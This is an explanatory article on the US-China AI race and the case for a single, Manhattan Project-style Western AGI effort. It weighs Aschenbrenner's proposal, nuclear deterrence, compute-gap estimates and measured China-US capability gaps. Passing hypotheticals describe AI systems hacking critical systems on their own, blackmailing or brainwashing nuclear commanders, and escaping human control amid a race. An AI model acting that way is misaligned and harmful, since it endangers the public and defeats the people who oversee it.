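# The AI race between the West and China, and whether the West needs one concentrated effort

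## What are the AI race with China and the proposal for a concentrated Western effort?

The AI race with China is the competition between China and the West, meaning the United States and its allies, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Nearly all the leading Western developers are American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies. Some writers and officials think the West should instead pool its researchers, chips and money in one project, which they usually compare to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They mainly worry that China will otherwise build a decisive technology first and use it to dominate the West.

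### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers do not always distinguish the two. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of economic relations with China. The commission repeated its 2024 definition in *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper on China's open AI strategy. A system that beats the best humans at everything would probably arrive later than one that matches capable humans at most things, and would be more dangerous if a rival had it. People who disagree about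 whether China could reach AGI first may therefore be using different definitions.

The US government has also made the term "superintelligence" more confusing. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI* reports that the existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now, and that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose another. Federal agencies would therefore call an ordinary chatbot "Super Intelligence", even though it isn't superintelligent in the older sense.

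A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines both terms similarly. A lead is a length of time. If an American company reaches a level of capability in January and a Chinese company reaches it in August, the American lead is seven months. A rival can shorten a lead without matching the leader's research. It can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

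Centralisation, or consolidation, means combining the leading Western AGI developers into one project, under a government or closely tied to one.

### Three contests that people call a race

In the commercial race, companies compete for customers. A company can do well with a product that is cheaper or easier to use than the most capable model, and American companies compete with each other as much as with Chinese ones.

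The AI "race" can mean a competition between states for economic and military advantage. Trump used the word in this sense in his November 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, where he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The commission had argued in 2024 that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. Its list of those technologies included quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI.

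The race to AGI is narrower and, at least in theory, has a finish line. China could be competing hard for industrial and military advantage without making this race its priority. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have driven Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. *Two Loops* makes a related point about manufacturing. Chinese factories that use AI generate data for improving it, and open models reduce the compute they need to do so, so even successful American controls on training compute might not prevent a Chinese advantage in the physical economy.

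If that is right, a Chinese lead in factory automation is weak evidence that China is about to build AGI. It also means that a Western victory in the race to AGI might leave the industrial contest open, unless AGI would settle every other contest too, which is a premise of the case for consolidation.

### The argument for consolidation

The argument has four premises:

1. The first state to build AGI could use it to dominate the others.
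2. China could be that state.
3. A pooled Western effort would be faster, or more secure, than separate companies.
4. The costs of pooling are acceptable.

Supporters of the proposal conclude from these four premises that the West should consolidate. All four must hold, because the West would have little reason to reorganise its industry if it would stay comfortably ahead anyway or if second place would be tolerable. The following sections assess the premises.

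China might get a powerful system early by stealing one, even if its own research lags behind that of American companies. This is why "faster, or more secure" covers two different benefits. Speed helps if China is catching up through its own work, while better security makes it harder for China to copy American systems. A project could easily gain one at the expense of the other, because strict vetting and isolated offices make theft harder but probably slow research. To defend the premise about costs, a supporter has to show that one project is better than the alternatives, which include tighter export controls and government help with security at companies that remain separate.

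### Where the proposal came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI capabilities to keep improving sharply until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was near. He thought this might happen faster if an AI system did something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own, or if Chinese spies were found to have penetrated American laboratories. He compared the pace he expected to March 2020, when Congress moved within weeks to spend trillions of dollars on the Covid pandemic.

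The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), Congress would pay for chips and power on an enormous scale, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required outright nationalisation. He thought AI companies would more likely have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or that the government would form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers.

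Aschenbrenner thought security alone was reason enough for a single project. He argued that a startup cannot protect its model weights, the trained parameters that amount to a copy of the system, against a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. He thought only a government could provide the extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres that protection would take. He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. And he feared that competing companies would rush through an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that would follow once AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety. He thought a lead of even months might be decisive in a conflict, a claim that falls under the first premise.

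Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction about what Washington will do, but he spent most of the chapter arguing that a government project would be the least bad option, which makes it a proposal too. The prediction and the proposal need different evidence, because officials might well take control in a moment of alarm and then manage the work badly. Aschenbrenner conceded that he was not confident a government project would handle the safety problems competently. As of December 2026 the United States has no such project, although his forecast runs until 2028.

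The idea gained official support five months after he published it. In November 2024 all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved a report with 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to assign a "DX Rating", the mark of a top-priority defence programme, to items needed for AI development.

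In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained that the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, the chips already in American data centres, and ordinary equipment such as electrical transformers. The government could not seize private assets, but Ball thought the result would still come close to a command economy for anything the project needed.

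Congress could have adopted both measures without merging any companies, leaving OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as rivals with government contracts. Ball asked whether the commission wanted a merger and, if so, who would choose among the companies' different technical approaches. The commission had not addressed either question.

Ball's larger complaint was that the rest of the report hardly supports its leading recommendation. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere else in almost 800 pages. He suspected that some of the authors had inserted the passage as a trial balloon, though he more or less admitted that this was a guess. In its chapter on emerging technologies, the commission found that the United States led in AI models and total compute, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips. The commission also found that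 China was advancing rapidly, which is a reason for concern, but it never explained why the United States should replace the arrangement that had given it the lead. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter.

Ball also doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. He thought AGI might turn out to be more like electricity or the computer, which every modern army depends on but nobody would develop through a Manhattan Project. He added that a contest between state-directed programmes might suit China better, since China can build power supplies quickly and could order its companies to put their chips in one place. He also questioned whether giant data centres would be worth their cost. That doubt looks weaker now, as *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an investment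 surge that was under way by August 2026. But private companies are paying for most of the construction, which makes it harder to answer Ball's question about what the government would add.

By November 2025, the commission's leading recommendation had become a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. According to UA.News's *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission warned in its 2026 report that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, and judged that China still had far less compute, mainly because of American export restrictions.

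### From free competition to a state project

There are several arrangements between leaving AI companies alone and nationalising them. Under free competition, companies decide what to build and release, subject only to the laws that bind any business. Under regulated competition, they still compete, but the government sets binding conditions, such as a licence or a safety test before release.

Government part-ownership means the state holds shares in one or more developers. This does not necessarily bring developers together, since a government can own stakes in several companies that still compete with each other. The Congressional Research Service discusses such stakes mainly as a way to spread the wealth AI produces.

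In a public-private consortium, companies pool some of their chips, staff or research under a common plan, and the government takes part as funder, customer or partner. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would be a far-reaching example. In a single state project, the government owns and directs the work, as it did with the atomic bomb. Only a state project, or a consortium that included the leading developers, would count as centralisation.

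The Genesis Mission, a large national programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, falls outside this range. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a plan for the Department of Energy to join supercomputers and scientific data in "one cooperative system for research" through its national laboratories. The plan pools scientific resources but leaves the AGI developers separate.

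### The American position in December 2026

The United States is still near the free-competition end. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credited the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The same order gave the government a preview of powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft (GigaLaw, *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*). The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scheme voluntary and interprets it as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Aschenbrenner had expected roughly this kind of alarm to push the government towards taking charge, but so far it has led to a voluntary preview.

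On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies also promised to meet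 regularly to set safety standards, but not to build models together.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It is a task force for coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies and the public, and it does not develop AI. Crowell & Moring expected it to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. El Cronista, in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, found nothing in the first announcements giving the task force power to enforce the Accord, and noted that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

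Most recently, members of the task force met the six companies on December 3 to set deadlines. As CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. None of these commitments requires the companies to share chips or researchers, or to give the government a stake.

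## Would the country that builds AGI first dominate the other?

The case for consolidation starts from the claim that the first country to build AGI could use it to dominate the others. The usual term for this kind of superiority is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A government could decline to use such an advantage, but if it did use it, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy (definition quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

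Bostrom thought the outcome depended heavily on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other had started. If the same change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If it took months or a few years, either outcome could happen. Current forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly fall in that middle range, so people argue about whether a lead of six months or two years would be enough.

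Whether the leading project could dominate depends partly on how fast it progresses, how long that rapid progress could continue, and how far it could manage without outsiders, according to *AGI and World Government* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A project that still needed foreign chipmaking equipment would be vulnerable, because other countries could withhold the equipment, or threaten war, until it shared its model. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in control, since its own government could take it over. The winner might also be a small group within the leading country, which is a different problem from one country dominating another.

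### From a small lead to a large one

The argument that the first country to build AGI would dominate the other starts with AI systems becoming good enough to do AI research. Progress would then accelerate, because a developer could run huge numbers of these systems day and night. A lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does today, and the leader would use that advantage for weapons, hacking or economic output before its rival caught up.

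Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. As they describe it, once AI does most of the research, any gap "could only grow over time", and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. This claim is too strong. If both sides accelerate in the same way and one starts six months later, the gap in capability widens, but the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader. The lead in time grows only if the follower fails to automate its research, or if being ahead brings the leader something extra, such as revenue for more chips.

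The doctrine also assumes that people stay in control of what they build. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race makes people more likely to lose control, in which case neither country would dominate.

If the effective compute behind the best models grows about twentyfold a year, a developer with a six-month lead has √20, or about 4.5, times the effective compute of its rival. The twentyfold figure combines a roughly sixfold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with an assumed 3.4-fold annual growth in hardware.

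Now suppose automated research makes the leader's progress five times faster, while the follower stays six calendar months behind. In six months the leader makes two and a half years of progress at the old rate, so the gap becomes 20 to the power of 2.5, or about 1,800.

| Pace of the leader's progress | Gap in effective compute from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 times |
| Twice as fast | 20 times |
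| Five times as fast for algorithms, normal for hardware | 160 times |
| Five times as fast for both | 1,800 times |

The last two rows differ so much because the larger number assumes that chip factories and power stations speed up as much as software does. They probably wouldn't, at least at first. The example also assumes that the faster pace lasts for at least six months without diminishing returns, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower never sped up, the gap after a year of fivefold progress by the leader would be about 700,000, and the follower would need four and a half years to reach the level the leader had already reached.

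However, a lead in effective compute doesn't give a country an equal lead in military power. A model with 1,800 times the effective compute of another isn't 1,800 times better at designing missiles, and the country would still have to build them. Nobody knows how much strategic advantage a given lead in effective compute would provide.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The early part of the mechanism is already visible at Anthropic. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's index of benchmark scores about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence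 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured change in overall progress. Either they overestimate how much the model helps them, or much of each person's productivity gain does not speed up the company's overall progress.

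In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's estimates to calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. The forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

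Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an AI researcher of that kind in 2027 is a little less likely than not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. He uses little or no Anthropic data, so he doesn't directly contradict METR. Outsiders can't settle this by checking METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

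A doubling is much less than a fivefold increase. If it carried over to effective compute, a six-month lead would give the leader about 20 times as much as its rival, rather than 4.5 times. Anyone who argues that the leader would dominate would still have to explain what a country could do with that advantage.

### Turning a lead into military superiority

Aschenbrenner tries to explain this in *The free world must prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three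 years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

For the longer leads, the numbers roughly support the claim of dominance. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of technology. A six-month lead equals only about five years, and armies don't usually collapse because their equipment is five years older than the enemy's. Aschenbrenner argues separately that even a short lead could be decisive, because in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate AI of about human level from AI far above it. The side with the better AI might then win by hacking, with small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, or with new biological weapons, before it had re-equipped its army. He calls this plausible, but he is much more confident that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

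Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. He says better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

### Could nuclear weapons still deter a superintelligent rival?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks nuclear weapons could protect the country that falls behind from being dominated. He makes this argument in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so the size of armies and economies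 mattered a lot. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't gotten it to give up its weapons.

To change this, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that removed any real chance of retaliation or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also use decoys to make the strike harder. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, America, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior,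 Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon credits this suggestion to Andrew Lim.

A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Fearon thinks a frightened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and hide them there, just as smugglers move large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

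Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. China would accept a very high risk to avoid conquest. It might not accept as much over a distant ally or a trade dispute, so deterrence leaves many of its lesser interests unprotected. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country seize or defend marginal territory, and he worries that China could use AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

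Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence on the ground that nobody can define it. A threat that is hard to conceive of, like viruses before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even mistaken fears of a first strike could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

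These are good reasons not to be certain. But a government planning a disarming strike would itself need to be nearly certain of success, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several of its cities. Fearon therefore needs to show only that an attacker would have enough doubt to hold back, even if such a strike is possible. An untested plan would leave an attacker with plenty of doubt.

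He is less sure about two scenarios. In the first, AGI can brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, and he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. In the second, one side's AI clears every hostile intrusion from its own networks while shutting down the other side's command and communications. That could make a conventional attack much more effective, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether the scenario is realistic.

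A state could also be too late if it waited to see its rival's superintelligence before protecting its weapons. New submarines and hidden stockpiles take years to prepare, while an intelligence explosion might take months.

### Production delays, copying and theft

The attacker would have to build its weapons too. Fearon expects a delay between having an idea for a weapon and having the weapon, because engineers must design it, factories must produce it and soldiers must learn to use it. These steps involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build factories that produce more robots. This may be right eventually, but people would have to build the first such factories with ordinary supply chains, and a rival could use that time to respond. Cyberweapons are the main exception because software needs no factory, so if a lead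 of a few months could be decisive anywhere, it would probably be in cyberwarfare.

The race also probably has no finish line. An atomic bomb either works or it doesn't, but AI can be superhuman at mathematics and still be bad at running a shipyard. Amadori and colleagues describe a group of experts who expect AI to take over many human jobs without ever producing weapons that let one country prevail over all others. If they are right, each advance will bring only a limited advantage until rivals copy or counter it.

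Supporters of the dominance argument can answer that gradual change may still be fast. In the compute example, the gap grows without any sudden jump and still reaches 1,800. The lack of a threshold is therefore a weaker objection than the delay in production. It is still a reason to doubt that reaching AGI a week or a month before China would decide the outcome by itself.

A leader also has to keep its methods secret. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner wrote that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might overtake the United States by being less careful. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights. If they are right, an American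 lead is unlikely to bring lasting dominance unless security gets much better first.

Stealing algorithms would close only part of the gap, though, because the thief wouldn't get the leader's chips. At the normal pace, the 4.5-fold gap from a six-month lead consists of a factor of about 2.45 from algorithms and 1.84 from hardware, so a thief who copied every algorithm would still be behind by a factor of about 1.84. Stolen models also go out of date. If the leader is moving at five times the normal pace, it makes six months' worth of progress in about five weeks. The thief would need continuing access, or would have to use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

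### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery suggests how a cyber advantage might work. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies had already reported them to the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses.

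Parts of this fit the dominance argument. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have very advanced models, learned of a problem with everyone else's security that the public didn't know about. A government that kept such a discovery secret might have been able to exploit it against a rival, although the companies haven't disclosed what an attacker could do with it. Repairs are also slow. Although the two companies knew about the problem before almost anyone, they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Their earlier plans had put that several years away.

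But neither company had this kind of knowledge to itself. They haven't disclosed how far apart their discoveries were, or whether they found the same weaknesses. Still, if two American competitors can make such discoveries separately, a Chinese developer might make them too. The companies seem to agree, since they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The defence also already existed, because cryptographers had written the new standards to resist quantum computers. A country that relied on a secret mathematical weakness could lose its advantage if a rival found the same weakness or upgraded its software.

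The findings barely weaken Fearon's argument about nuclear forces. He suggests protecting radio links to weapons with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that the sender and receiver share in advance. A mathematical discovery might weaken the encryption, but it wouldn't help anyone guess a random code used only once.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also dominate without fighting, by growing so fast that other countries became unimportant. Aschenbrenner thinks that full automation could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster one will be about ten times larger after ten years.

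But this requires the slower country to go without the technology for the whole decade. If it adopts the same machines one year late and then grows just as fast, the leader's economy will stay only about 26% larger. A one-year lead would give a huge advantage only if growth were far faster than Aschenbrenner's figure. For example, an economy that doubled every three months would be roughly 16 times larger than a rival one year behind. It is hard to imagine growth that fast soon, even with many robots, because mining, construction and laying power lines take time. Forethought takes seriously some more extreme possibilities, including a project that automates over 99% of the economy and claims resources in space before anyone else can, but admits that these are speculative.

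Fearon doubts that wealth would give a country control over a nuclear state. The American economy is far larger than North Korea's, yet this has given Washington little power over the Kim government. He is convincing about conquest, but less so about influence. A country with ten times China's output could outspend it on allies, decide who got the best technology and set the terms of most trade. China might be safe from invasion and still lose much of its influence over world affairs. This would fall short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but many Chinese officials would probably call it domination, as would many Americans if the positions were reversed.

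### Matching China and beating China

People who fear that China will build AGI first may want the West to match China, so that China never gets far enough ahead to dominate it. Or they may want the West to beat China and become dominant itself, which is much harder.

Suppose one country can dominate the other only if its lead in AGI exceeds a certain length. If that length is two years, neither side can dominate while the gap is smaller than that, so a West that was six months behind would be uncomfortable but not helpless. If it is one month, almost any lead is enough for dominance, and each side has to be ahead to avoid being dominated.

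Even someone who only wants to be safe has to ask how long a lead one country would need to dominate the other. Fearon's argument implies that no realistic lead would be long enough to dominate a nuclear state when its vital interests are at stake. The rapid intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes could reduce the necessary lead to months. Production delays would lengthen it, while cyberweapons would shorten it. On present evidence, a lead of a few months looks unlikely to let either country conquer the other, although it could matter a lot in a fight over Taiwan or in a cyberattack.

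Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should build a healthy lead over China and use it to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. According to Amadori and colleagues, his plan is to offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. China would accept limits on the technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States won't interfere in its affairs. China would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep that promise.

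A country trying only to match its rival would have different priorities from one trying to dominate. Fearon guesses that if both sides had AGI, defenders would have the advantage in conventional war, because attackers would have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Each side would also find it harder to trust its own systems, which the other might have penetrated, and this could make both more reluctant to start a conflict. To avoid domination, a government would therefore need AI good enough to find intrusions in its own networks, nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, backup communications and up-to-date cryptography. It could start on most of this now, whether or not it expected to reach AGI first.

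## How far is China behind the United States?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time has come from the United States. Most estimates made in 2026 are slightly shorter, but they are hard to compare because they use different methods and tests.

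### Measuring a gap in months

Researchers usually measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. For example, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. OpenAI had released a model of about the same overall ability, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, so K3 was about five months behind.

The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It matters more to anyone who fears domination, because it is how long the leader will have its best system to itself. But it can only be forecast, because it depends on how fast the follower will improve.

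The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Suppose instead that an American company is six months ahead and then doubles its pace for six months, while its Chinese rival keeps its old pace. The rival will end up where the American company was six months earlier, so the backward-looking gap will still be six months. But the American company will have made a year's worth of progress in that time, so the rival will need 12 months at its own pace to reach the American company's new level. This could already be starting to happen if AI is speeding up Anthropic's research as much as METR found.

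Measuring the gap only on the days Chinese models are released also understates the average gap. A Chinese model that is five months behind on its release day will be 11 months behind half a year later if no Chinese developer has released anything better. The average gap over those six months is eight months.

Epoch's figure comes from its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method. Each test has a difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability C should score about 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Epoch chooses the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count.

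Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough way to convert points into months. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months and eight points behind closed models on average since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The wait between open-weight releases may explain some of the difference between four months and seven.

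### Models that nobody outside can use

These estimates mostly date a capability from the day a company announces or releases a model, but its staff may have used the model for months by then. Anthropic employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company launched it for selected organisations on April 7, and released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on June 9. As scaling01 points out, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the February version was the same as the one in April. If the February version was about as good, counting from Fable 5's release underestimates the American lead by three and a half months.

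Public comparisons probably make China look closer to the United States than it is, although outsiders can't say by how much. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the real gap. In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing them was unclear. Both companies had unreleased models in recent months, since they used them to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

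### Estimates from before Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cybersecurity alone. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

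The best open-weight model in these tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, but in longer simulated attacks on whole networks it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it had only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI said its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

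Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models on a leaderboard at 2.7%, which sounds much smaller. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the leaderboard rise. If they rise slowly, 2.7% could mean that China is many months behind.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Some people concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model yet by a wide margin. Within hours of its launch, it topped the coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The ranking was for building web interfaces, according to *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026). Vals AI, another testing firm, ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk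 of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

A week after the launch, the UK government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results that suggested the opposite. They had jointly tested K3's cyber abilities on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University on exploiting known software flaws, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier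 US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released American models.

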